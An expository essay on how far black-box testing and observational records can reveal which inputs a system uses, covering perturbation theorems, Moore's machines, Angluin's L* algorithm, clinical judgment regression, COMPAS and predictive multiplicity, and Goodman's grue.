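Many systems take measurements as inputs, and a strong assumption about how the output varies with them can reduce the number of tests needed to the number of inputs. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem of this kind in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*. They asked vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, for the speed of a droplet falling past a ruler. A correct answer depends on how many pixels the droplet moves, how much length each pixel represents according to the ruler, and how many frames the camera took per second.

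Suppose a system has n positive inputs v₁, …, vₙ, and that its output is

π(v) = κ v₁^θ₁ v₂^θ₂ … vₙ^θₙ,

where κ is a positive constant. The exponent θᵢ describes how strongly the output depends on input i, and is zero if the system ignores that input. For the correct speed, all three exponents are 1.

An experimenter multiplies each input vᵢ by some positive number aᵢ and divides the new output by the old one. In this ratio, r, the constant κ and the original inputs cancel, which leaves

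log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + … + θₙ log aₙ.

If the experimenter makes several such changes, we can write the logarithms of the multipliers for each change as one row of a matrix U. All the results together are then

log r = Uθ,

where log r now stands for the list of log ratios and θ for the list of exponents.

Two systems with exponents θ and θ′ give the same results exactly when Uθ = Uθ′, or equivalently when U(θ − θ′) = 0. So the tests cannot distinguish two systems exactly when their exponents differ by a vector in the kernel of U, the set of vectors that U maps to zero. The results determine every exponent if and only if the kernel contains only the zero vector. This happens when U has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent (none is a combination of the others). The experimenter therefore needs at least n different changes.

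An example with two inputs shows what goes wrong with too few tests. If the frame rate is fixed, the droplet's speed depends only on its movement in pixels and the length per pixel. The experimenter can relabel the ruler so that every pixel stands for twice the length. The experimenter can also enlarge the whole picture, ruler included, to twice its size, which doubles the movement in pixels and halves the length per pixel. In base-2 logarithms of movement and length per pixel, the rows of U are (0, 1) for relabelling and (1, −1) for enlarging.

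| System | Exponents (movement, scale) | Output ratio after relabelling | Output ratio after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the speed correctly | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Always reports the same speed | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling alone can't distinguish the second system from the third, because its kernel consists of all vectors (t, 0). Enlarging alone can't distinguish the first from the third, because its kernel consists of all vectors (t, t). Only the zero vector is in both kernels, so the two tests together determine both exponents. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of 100 could not replace the enlarging test, because it only lengthens the first row without changing its direction.

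The paper's title applies to the claim that a system uses all its inputs, but one test can be enough for a narrower claim. Relabelling changes only the scale, so under the theorem's assumption, that test alone shows whether the system uses the ruler.

That assumption is strong. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that products of powers are essentially the only functions for which the ratio never depends on the starting values. If a system adds its two inputs, for example, doubling the second raises the output by half when both start at 1, but by only a tenth when the first starts at 9 instead. Ratios measured at one starting point would then be poor predictors of the ratios at others, and the theorem no longer guarantees that n tests are enough.

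### Testing three models with a falling droplet

Khanbayov and colleagues used 27 high-speed clips of droplets. They showed each clip with the ruler's original scale, half that scale and double that scale, and used three wordings of the prompt for each version, which made 243 questions for each model. In one part of the test, they asked what length the marks on the ruler stood for and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value.

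To interpret the scores, we need to know how well a model could do without using the ruler. The three scales are so far apart that no number is within 10% of two of them. They are equally common, and nothing else in the question indicates which one applies. A fixed answer can therefore be right at most a third of the time, and choosing at random among several answers can't do better. This blind baseline of 1/3 applies to any system that ignores the ruler, whether or not its output is a product of powers.

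All three models scored far below it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B got none of their 243 answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got one of 240 right, excluding three answers the researchers could not parse. Gemini and Qwen3-VL almost always answered 1 mm per mark, and Qwen2.5-VL nearly always answered 0.5 or 1 mm. The marks were 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm) apart. The researchers had also assumed 1 mm at first, but they caught the mistake because the speeds they calculated from the video differed from the speed of free fall by 40% on average.

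A score of 1/3 is no better evidence than a score of zero that a model used the video, because the difference depends only on which number the model repeats. When the researchers told the models to report the ruler's original scale whatever the video showed, all three did so every time and scored exactly 1/3. The repeated answers are more informative than the score. Qwen3-VL gave the same length on all 243 questions, so changing the scale did not affect its answer.

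The reported speeds were harder to interpret. Only Qwen2.5-VL received all three changes the theorem requires: relabelling, resizing and a different stated frame rate. On average, halving the scale multiplied its reported speed by 0.794, which implies an exponent of +0.33, while doubling the scale multiplied it by 0.808, which implies an exponent of −0.31. No single exponent fits both results, so this model falls outside the family the theorem covers, as Khanbayov and colleagues admit. Stating a different frame rate had more effect, but whether the speed changed too much or too little depends on whether one uses the average or the median.

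So the experimenters could not use the theorem to determine which inputs Qwen2.5-VL used, even with a full set of tests. They did learn, by trying two sizes of the same change, that their assumption was false. They never changed the frame rate for the other two models, so the results could not show whether those models used it.

Giving the scale as text removed the need to read the ruler, but still none of the models produced the pattern of a correct measurement. At least part of the problem must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in converting pixels to lengths or in handling an unfamiliar kind of prompt. All 27 clips came from one recording session, so the results may not hold for other videos.

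### Systems with memory

The results so far assume that earlier inputs have no effect on the current output. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that don't meet this assumption. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. An input can change the machine's state, and the output depends on the current state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the observer doesn't know how many states it might have. For any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. A loan box might follow "A and B" for a thousand applications and then approve everyone. An observer who stopped after a thousand could not tell it from a box that always follows the rule, and testing a thousand more would not rule out a box that changes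 after two thousand. A lecture at the University of Warsaw makes the same point about machines that answer yes or no to a sequence of inputs, since infinitely many of them match any finite set of answers.

A finite number of tests can be enough if the number of states is limited. A box with at most a hundred states can't count to a thousand, so it can't be set to change its behavior at the thousandth application. If two machines with at most n states each behave differently, they differ on some sequence of no more than 2n − 2 inputs. Suppose a box has two buttons, a light and at most four states, and the observer can reset it before each test. Trying all 127 sequences of up to six presses, including the empty one, determines how the box responds to every longer sequence too.

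But a small limit on states is a strong assumption. Twenty on/off memory cells together have over a million possible states, enough to count to a million, so it would be absurd to assume that an ordinary computer has only a hundred.

A tester may also learn more if they can reset the box or test several identical copies. Suppose a box remembers whether the last applicant had an income and whether they owned a home. One button displays the first fact, another displays the second, and pressing either erases both. A tester with two identical copies can learn both facts by pressing a different button on each, but can learn only one fact from a single copy. Moore described a machine with the same property and compared it to the uncertainty principle in physics, since measuring one thing destroys the chance to measure the other.

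### Angluin's algorithm

Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible. For a box with two buttons and at most a hundred states, the observer would have to try every sequence of up to 198 presses, about 8 × 10⁵⁹ in all. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced a much faster method, now known as L*, which also needs a second kind of query.

In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and gets a yes or no answer. An observer of a black box can do this by resetting the box and entering the sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine to a teacher, who either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which it is wrong.

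The learner keeps a list of button sequences that lead to different states and a list of tests that tell those states apart. Two sequences seem to lead to the same state if every test on the list gives the same result after either one. If pressing one more button gives results that match no known state, the learner adds a new state. Once every button leads from every known state to a known state, the learner can propose a complete machine.

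*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, works through an example with two inputs, a and b. We can picture them as buttons on a box with a light. Button a does nothing, and the light is on when the number of b presses is 3, 7, 11 and so on.

At first the light is off, and it stays off after one press of either button. The learner proposes a machine with one state whose light never comes on. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb.

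The learner now looks for the point where the proposed machine goes wrong. In that machine, one b leaves the box in its starting state, so pressing bb next should have the same effect as pressing bb at the start. But bb turns the light on after one b and not at the start. The box must have a second state, which it reaches after one b, and bb is a test that separates the two. For a long counterexample, the learner can find the mistake by binary search, just as we found the relevant feature.

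The learner's next proposal has two states, but its light still never comes on, so the teacher can give bbb again. The learner then finds a third state, reached by bb, and adds the single press b to the tests. Pressing b again from that state gives a pattern of test results that matches none of the three known states, so the learner adds a fourth without the teacher's help.

| Presses so far | Light now | Light after b | Light after bb |
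|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off | Off |
| b | Off | Off | On |
| bb | Off | On | Off |
| bbb | On | Off | Off |

A fourth b gives the first row again, so the table is complete. The learner proposes a four-state machine, and the teacher confirms it.

Suppose the smallest machine that behaves like the box has m states and s possible inputs, and the longest counterexample is n inputs long. According to the University of Oxford notes, the learner needs at most m equivalence queries and about m log₂ n + m²(1 + s) membership queries. For a hundred states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to a thousand presses, that comes to about 31,000 membership queries.

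Much of this speed comes from the counterexamples. A lock that opens for one sequence of 30 presses on two buttons needs only 32 states. Angluin showed that if the teacher only says whether a proposal is right or wrong, the learner may need about a billion queries to find the combination. If the teacher gives counterexamples, the learner can propose a lock that never opens, and the teacher must reply with the combination because it is the only counterexample.

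An observer of a real black box usually has no such teacher. Angluin suggested testing each proposal on random inputs instead and treating any wrong prediction as a counterexample. This guarantees only that the final proposal is probably right about most inputs drawn the same way. Random presses would almost never open the 30-press lock, so the learner would probably conclude that it never opens.

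Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, wrote the algorithm in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved what the program guarantees with and without a perfect teacher. If the box has finitely many states and every counterexample is genuine, the learner always finishes, and its machine never has more states than the smallest correct one. If the teacher also confirms only correct proposals, the machine is exactly right. A learner that relies on random tests can therefore miss states but can't add unnecessary ones, because it adds a state only when a test has distinguished it from all the others.

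A learned model can reveal genuine faults even if it is missing states, because testers can check any suspicious response on the real software. Mascherbauer and Aichernig mention researchers who used learned models to find security flaws in implementations of TLS, which encrypts internet traffic, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers.

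Even a perfect teacher confirms only that the proposed machine behaves like the box. The box with the light might count b presses up to four and start again, or it might count up to eight and turn the light on at three and at seven. The learner would propose the same four-state machine for both, and the teacher would correctly confirm it. No sequence of presses can distinguish these two internal mechanisms, as with Anderson's mimicry theorem.

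## Features that occur together in real decisions

Finding a rule in a few hundred tests requires choosing the system's inputs freely, which outsiders often can't do. A court won't run its risk software on imaginary defendants for a journalist, and nobody can repeat a psychiatrist's past diagnoses with one symptom changed. These outsiders have only records of real cases, in which features tend to occur together. For example, older defendants have had more time to accumulate convictions, and people with steady incomes are more likely to own homes.

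In the loan box's records, B and C match every time, so no number of records can tell them apart. Most real features match less closely, so the records contain some evidence. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of two features plus random noise. How precisely n records determine each weight depends on n(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the features. If r is 0.98, 10,000 records determine the weights about as precisely as 396 records would if the features were uncorrelated. A large number of records can therefore make up for a strong correlation, but only if the observer has the right kind of formula and a record of every input the system received, and in practice the observer often has neither.

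### A regression model of a judge

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s when they studied how clinicians combine information about a patient. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the method to a 1955 paper by Hammond. Ten clinicians had estimated patients' IQs from their responses to inkblots. Hammond fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgements of 39 others. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgements was 0.85.

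Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, worked out what such a formula can tell us. The judge sees the same k numbers about every person and gives each a rating, J. The model is a weighted sum,

J = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

and a regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and another two rated the sociability of 150 people from eight personality scores. All four repeated their ratings several days later, so Hoffman could see how consistent they were. For one judge of intelligence, the formula's predictions correlated 0.948 with the ratings, which left nothing systematic to explain, since the judge's own two sets of ratings correlated only 0.876. For the other, the correlation was 0.829, or 0.907 after a correction for inconsistency.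 That left 17.7% of the variation unexplained.

It is tempting to read the weights as a list of what the judge relied on. Hoffman used a textbook example to show the danger. The ratings correlate 0.400 with the first piece of information and 0.000 with the second, and the two pieces of information correlate 0.707 with each other. With all the variables on a standard scale, the regression weights are

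β₁ = (0.400 − 0.000 × 0.707) / (1 − 0.707²) = 0.800

β₂ = (0.000 − 0.400 × 0.707) / (1 − 0.707²) = −0.566.

The second piece of information is uncorrelated with the ratings but gets a large negative weight. Statisticians call it a suppressor because it improves the prediction by cancelling a part of the first piece that is unrelated to the ratings. Hoffman pointed out that an investigator could add such a variable to the analysis afterward, and it might get a substantial weight even though the judge had never seen it.

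He proposed relative weights instead:

wᵢ = βᵢrᵢ / R²,

where rᵢ is the correlation of item i with the ratings, and R is the correlation of the whole formula's predictions with the ratings. Relative weights always add up to 1. In the example R² is 0.320, so the first item gets (0.800 × 0.400) / 0.320 = 1.000 and the second gets 0.000.

But an item can have a relative weight of zero even if the judge used it. Imagine a teacher who rates pupils' natural ability from their exam marks and their hours of private coaching. Coaching raises marks, so the teacher lowers coached pupils' ratings by just enough to compensate. The ratings then don't correlate with coaching, because the teacher took it into account every time. A teacher who used weights of 0.800 and −0.566, with some random variation, would produce the three correlations in Hoffman's example. A teacher who had never seen the coaching hours,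 but had a separate measure of what each pupil could do without coaching, could produce the same correlations. An investigator who had only the marks, the coaching hours and the ratings could not tell these teachers apart.

Hoffman also considered the opposite mistake, giving weight to a feature the judge ignored. Suppose a judge estimates a child's intelligence from school marks alone, although the form also gives the father's IQ, which is correlated with marks. In the simplest case, the father's IQ gets no weight. If the ratings correlate 0.80 with marks, and marks correlate 0.60 with father's IQ, the ratings will correlate 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 with father's IQ. The regression weight for father's IQ is then (0.48 − 0.80 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0, and its relative weight is also zero.

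Hoffman concluded that relative weights avoid the spurious effects of ordinary regression. This seems too strong, because those effects cancel only if marks affect the ratings in the way the formula assumes. A judge might give extra credit for very high marks, which a straight line can't represent. If the fathers of the top pupils also have higher IQs than a straight line would predict from the marks, father's IQ will receive some of the weight that belongs to marks. Father's IQ can also gain weight if the file records the marks less accurately than the judge saw them.

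Hoffman also didn't think that a formula that predicted perfectly would reveal the mental process. X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) look like different calculations, but they give the same answer whenever the sum is positive, so no set of judgements could show which one a person was using. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Aragonite and calcite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but optical tests reveal different crystal structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the calcite a paramorph. Like the chemical formula, a regression model can be correct without specifying the structure. Hoffman said we don't know how accurately the model represents the underlying process. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later took him to mean something stronger, that judges don't compute a weighted average but behave as if they did.

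### Why the wrong formula can predict well

One of the psychologists who rated sociability had said in detail how he did it: he paid attention mainly to extreme scores, and treated some scores as pairs that mattered only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman built these claims into a more complicated formula that multiplied the paired scores and gave less weight to scores near the average. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, slightly below the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think their judgement is more complex than it is.

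The psychologist may still have been right about himself, because a weighted sum can closely match the decisions of a rule that combines features differently. For example, a rule might require an applicant to have both income and a home. If half the applicants have each feature, independently of the other, the best weighted sum correlates 0.82 with the rule's decisions. If half still have each feature but four in five have both or neither, the correlation rises to 0.91. So the more often features occur together, the less we can learn from a good fit about how the judge combines them.

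A later analysis supports this doubt. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected clinicians' judgements of mental disorder based on profiles from a personality test, the MMPI. Researchers searched these data for decades but found no sign that clinicians do more than add up scores. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, Ganzach (1995) tried models that include scatter, a measure of how much the scores within one patient's profile differ from each other. A flat profile and a jagged one can have the same average score but different scatter. These models fitted the judgements better than the linear model did, and the departures from linearity made psychological sense. Ganzach attributed the earlier failures to a lack of good nonlinear models. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues had called clinicians' inferences "nearly identical" with multiple regression, but according to Dhami and Mumpower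 he later admitted overemphasising the technique.

The weights in a weighted sum may hardly affect how well it predicts. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how a university department would rate 111 of its graduate students, using their admission test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Weights fitted to half the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the department's, although that figure is based on 23 students.

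Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. Dawes reports that an investigator needs some 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights beat equal ones on new cases. Choosing the predictors and whether each counts for or against matters more than the exact weights, and people are good at both. Errors in the weights also matter less when the predictors are correlated. If one judge gives test scores three times as much weight as grades, and another does the reverse, their totals correlate 0.60 when scores and grades are uncorrelated, 0.88 when scores and grades correlate 0.6, and 0.97 when they correlate 0.9. The higher this correlation, the less the choice of weights affects predictions of how students will do, and the harder it is to tell whether a judge cares more about scores or grades.

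### COMPAS and race

Software that scores people raises the same difficulty, with more at stake. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. It takes 137 items from a questionnaire and criminal records, and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its maker has not published the full calculation. In 2016 journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their analysis.

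ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for a new crime within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. These gaps matter for the debate about fairness, but they don't show that COMPAS uses race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, because younger people reoffend more and the Black defendants were younger on average.

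ProPublica's other analysis came closer to addressing what COMPAS uses. It was a regression on 6,172 defendants that used race, age, sex, number of previous offences, type of charge, and whether the person later reoffended to predict who would get a medium or high score. With the other factors equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. According to the published weights, a white man between 25 and 45 who has no previous offences, is charged with a felony and does not reoffend has about an 18% chance of a medium or high score. The chance is about 26% for a Black man who is otherwise the same.

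Rudin and colleagues argued that race might get this weight because the regression had the wrong formula for age, which is the kind of error Hoffman feared for father's IQ. They tried to work out how COMPAS uses age, which is hard because age is probably correlated with many questionnaire answers that ProPublica didn't have. Its file lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on drug use.

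Their solution relied on the company's own documentation, which lists the ingredients of the score but not the weights. By their reading, only a defendant's current age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest possible score at any age should therefore belong to someone just arrested for the first time who has no other risk factors. If the file contains such a person for most ages, the lowest scores will show the effect of age alone, however strongly age is correlated with the missing answers. The documentation describes a formula in which each extra year counts the same, so those lowest scores should lie on a straight line.

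The effect of an extra year of age on both scores varied with age. For the general risk score, each year lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, the slope was 0.205 a year up to about 22 and 0.070 in the years just after.

Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the published table puts defendants in three age bands, with cut-offs at 25 and 45. Bands can cause the same problem as a linear term. On the reconstructed curve, an 18-year-old gets about 0.92 more on the raw violence score than an otherwise identical 24-year-old, and ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age. If Black defendants in the youngest band are younger than the white defendants in it, part of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

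Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each general score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history and age, with and without race. The table gives each method's typical error in raw score points.

| Method | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
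| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Including race reduced the error by less than 3% in every case, and by about the same amount for the violence score. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

The small improvement is good evidence that a defendant's race tells us little about their score beyond what age and criminal history do, but it is weaker evidence that the program doesn't use race. In the loan box's records, adding the district to a model that already has home ownership improves nothing, even if the box uses only the district. The reconstruction also assumes that the file has someone with no other risk factors at most ages, and nobody could check this against the missing answers. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the makers of COMPAS could verify their account. Their case against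 ProPublica's regression is stronger than their case about COMPAS, because a weight for race is not evidence that the program uses race if the weight might come from a mistake about age.

### Equal accuracy and equal decisions

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor with two features was "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS with its 137. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the two features were age and the total number of previous convictions, and the small model matched COMPAS in bias as well as accuracy.

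It doesn't follow that COMPAS relies on those two features, or even that it makes the same decisions as the small model. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 people, or 65%, if we treat a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Another system with the same accuracy might agree with COMPAS about everyone, or it might disagree about as many as 70% of them, if the 35% whom each system got wrong were entirely different people.

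Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this possibility predictive multiplicity. It occurs when models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions for some of the same people. In their example, two yes/no features divide 100 people into four groups of 25. The outcome is "yes" for people with exactly one of the features, as in the loan box. The models must add up weighted features and apply a cut-off, and four of them tie for best.

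| Features | Outcome | "Either" | "Only the second" | "Only the first" | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is right about 75 people, but any two of them disagree about 50, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

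Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction from the most accurate model would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if a single competitor replaced the most accurate model. For models that predict new arrests from ProPublica's data, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44% when competitors could make up to one percentage point more errors than the best model. Across eight sets of data on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent crime, choosing a competing model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

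Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. Marx and colleagues show two models that had the same error rate, 33.4%, and made the same prediction for every person in the test data. In one, being 25 or younger had a weight of 0.5, compared with 16.4 for having at least two previous offences. In the other, the weights were 10.3 and 19.8. Someone who had only the decisions on those people could not tell whether youth counted for almost nothing or for a good deal. Yes/no predictions hide differences in estimated risk too. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example of two models that make identical yes/no predictions, even though one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

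Newer work suggests that decisions may conflict less often than the worst cases allow. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of 17,542 releases, with 43 features per person, they collected 78 scoring formulas of similar accuracy. The formulas' weights varied widely, but two formulas picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

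Accuracy alone would not guarantee such high agreement. If r of the 78 formulas are wrong about someone, then r(78 − r) pairs of formulas disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements is largest when the mistakes are spread evenly across people. In that case, if each formula is right 65% of the time, about 27 are wrong about each person, so 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs disagree and average agreement is only 54%. The real formulas agreed much more because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most of the disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

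Comparisons with the COMPAS figures need care. Singh and Castillo required every formula to raise the risk when a risk factor got worse, and to have similar error rates for different groups. Both requirements exclude some of the stranger competing formulas. A sample of 78 may also miss the models that disagree most. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 10% with an ordinary sample of 1,100 models, compared with 44% from an exact search. However, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set can closely approximate the results from about two million models if its members differ in both training data and settings.

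The 78 Catalan formulas show that quite different weights can produce nearly the same decisions on real people. A record of those decisions would therefore leave the weights largely undetermined, so high agreement does little to show which features a system uses.

### Direct and indirect influence

Whether a system "uses race" can be confusing, partly because information can reach a decision by different routes. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, distinguish direct influence, where the output depends on the feature itself, from indirect influence, where the output depends on other features that carry information about it. Their example is redlining, in which American lenders left race out of their decisions but used the applicant's postcode. In a segregated city, postcode is a proxy for race because the two are correlated. Changing only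 the race on a form would not change such a lender's decision.

Adler and colleagues measure both kinds of influence together by altering the other features until nobody can predict the feature of interest from them, then checking how much accuracy the system loses. For example, to remove information about district from applicants' incomes, they take someone whose income is higher than that of 30% of people in their district and replace it with the median of the 30th-percentile incomes from all the districts. Once they have done this for everyone, all the districts have the same distribution of incomes, but people keep their rank within their own district. They repeat the procedure for each of the other features, changing the data as little as possible.

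In a test on artificial data, feature A was a row number from 1 to 6,000, B was twice that number, and C was its negative, so any one of them determined the other two. The researchers trained a decision tree that used only A. Under an earlier method, which measures direct influence by scrambling features, scrambling A reduced the tree's agreement with its original answers to 50%, while scrambling B or C left it at 100%. Under the new procedure, agreement fell to 50% for A and 53% for both B and C.

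Adler and colleagues count this as a success, because B and C carry the information that the tree needs. But an observer learns almost nothing from those numbers about which of the three features the tree uses. Similarly, in the loan box's records, home ownership and district would have equal indirect influence whichever one the box used. Indirect influence is the right thing to measure if the worry is that a lender's decisions follow racial lines by any route, but it can't identify the route.

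Adler and colleagues also tried their procedure on COMPAS, as a demonstration rather than a verdict on the system. They couldn't run the program, so they trained two stand-ins, a decision tree and a support vector machine, to reproduce its low, medium and high labels from ten features in ProPublica's file. Each got about 63% of the labels right. Removing information about race lowered the tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the support vector machine's by 6. This is another case of predictive multiplicity, this time between two imitations of COMPAS. An audit of a stand-in reveals which features the stand-in uses, and these may not be the ones COMPAS uses.

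They also described COMPAS with a third stand-in, a list of 69 if-then rules, 36 of which mentioned race. For half of those 36, a version that didn't mention race worked about as well. A rule that mentions race may therefore work about as well without it, much as Rudin and colleagues found for their own models.

### Combinations that no real case contains

An observer with access to the system can submit a case that has one feature without the other, such as the loan applicant with a home outside the district. This works well for a rule that someone wrote down, because whoever wrote "A and B" has decided what should happen to such an applicant. It may work less well for a system that learned from past cases, because those cases may not have included one.

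*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) describes three models for credit decisions in a population where young people nearly always have low incomes and older people high ones. One model uses only income, another only age, and the third uses both. They make almost the same predictions for real applicants. To tell them apart, an auditor has to hold age fixed and vary income, which means inventing young people with very high incomes. But training evaluates a model only on cases like those in the data, where all three do about equally well, so what the chosen model does with a rich 20-year-old may be an accident.

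Suppose an auditor of the loan box redraws home ownership at random, as in the audits that change one feature at a time. Half of the altered forms have a combination of home and district that never occurred in the records. The sixteen functions that fit those records can give any decision on these forms, so the share of decisions that change can be anywhere from none to half. Sen and colleagues prove more generally that if many of the altered inputs land in a region with hardly any real cases, there are models that agree with the original on nearly all real cases but in which the same feature has a very different influence.

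The auditor's result is still true of the system. If the box approves 110 and refuses 101, home ownership is a relevant feature by our definition, and a homeowner outside the district would benefit from it. But the result may not explain the decisions on past applicants. If home ownership and district always matched in the data, a learned model could follow "A and B" for some mismatched inputs and a different rule for others without affecting any past applicant. An auditor should test unusual inputs to learn how the system will treat unusual people, but to learn why it refused a particular ordinary person, the auditor needs to check that the altered forms still resemble people who might apply.

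Psychologists had a similar argument about human judges. Egon Brunswik thought experimenters should draw their cases from the environment in which people make their judgements. His student Hammond explained that the cases should match the statistical properties of that environment, including the correlations between pieces of information, but need not look realistic. Dhami and Mumpower describe a 1987 study in which 21 engineers judged the safety of 40 real highways from ten facts about each, such as lane width. Cases like these show how engineers judge the roads they deal with, but the facts remain correlated and so are hard to separate.

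Invented cases can separate features that usually occur together, but the judge may not treat those cases in the usual way. Hoffman's psychologist volunteered an example. He said that if a person's scores otherwise suggested high sociability but two particular scores were both extremely low, he would doubt the reliability of the test. An experimenter who constructed that profile to measure the weight he gave the two scores would instead learn what he does when he thinks something has gone wrong.

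With software, one can also decide what the answers to the strange cases should be. Sen and colleagues have an auditor pick a feature whose influence looks suspicious. They then create cases that vary only that feature, ask an expert to label them, and retrain the model with these cases included. They prove that if two models disagree on at most a share ε₁ of real cases and a share ε₂ of the altered ones, their measured influences for that feature differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂. A model that closely matches the expert on both kinds of case must therefore rely on the feature about as much as the expert does. But retraining produces a new model, so it doesn't explain why the old one refused someone.

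## Whether simplicity can choose between hypotheses that fit

Most people who saw the loan box's past records would guess "A and B" or "A and C" long before they guessed that the box approves residents of the district who have both an income and a home, or neither. All three rules match the records, but the first two seem simpler. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories too, and an observer who can't test inputs for which the rules give different results may have few other grounds for choosing.

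Some preference among hypotheses is necessary. Of the sixteen functions that fit the records, eight approve applicant 110 and eight refuse. An observer who treats all sixteen as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about 110, or about any other untested input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies this point to an extreme case, Boltzmann brains, which are hypothetical observers that form by chance out of random heat, with false memories of an orderly past. It argues that without a built-in preference among hypotheses, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains, and that a general preference for simple hypotheses avoids this conclusion. But there are many ways to measure simplicity, and they can rank the same hypotheses differently.

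### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future time, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, one first seen in 2100 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Nobody expects it to be blue, even though the evidence fits both generalisations equally well.

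Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" has to include a date. But let "bleen" mean blue if someone observes the object before t, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to include the date in their definition of "green", as grue if someone observes the object before t, and bleen otherwise.

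The same thing can happen with the loan box. A different form could ask whether the applicant lives in the district (C), whether their answers about income and home are the same (E), and whether their answers about income and district are the same (G). C, E and G determine A and B, so this form carries the same information as the original.

| Rule | In terms of A, B and C | In terms of C, E and G |
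|---|---|---|
| Approve people with an income and a home | A and B | E and (C same as G) |
| Approve residents with both an income and a home, or neither | C and (A same as B) | C and E |

The strange policy is now the shorter one. We know from experience of lenders that nobody would design such a form, but we can't learn that by counting symbols.

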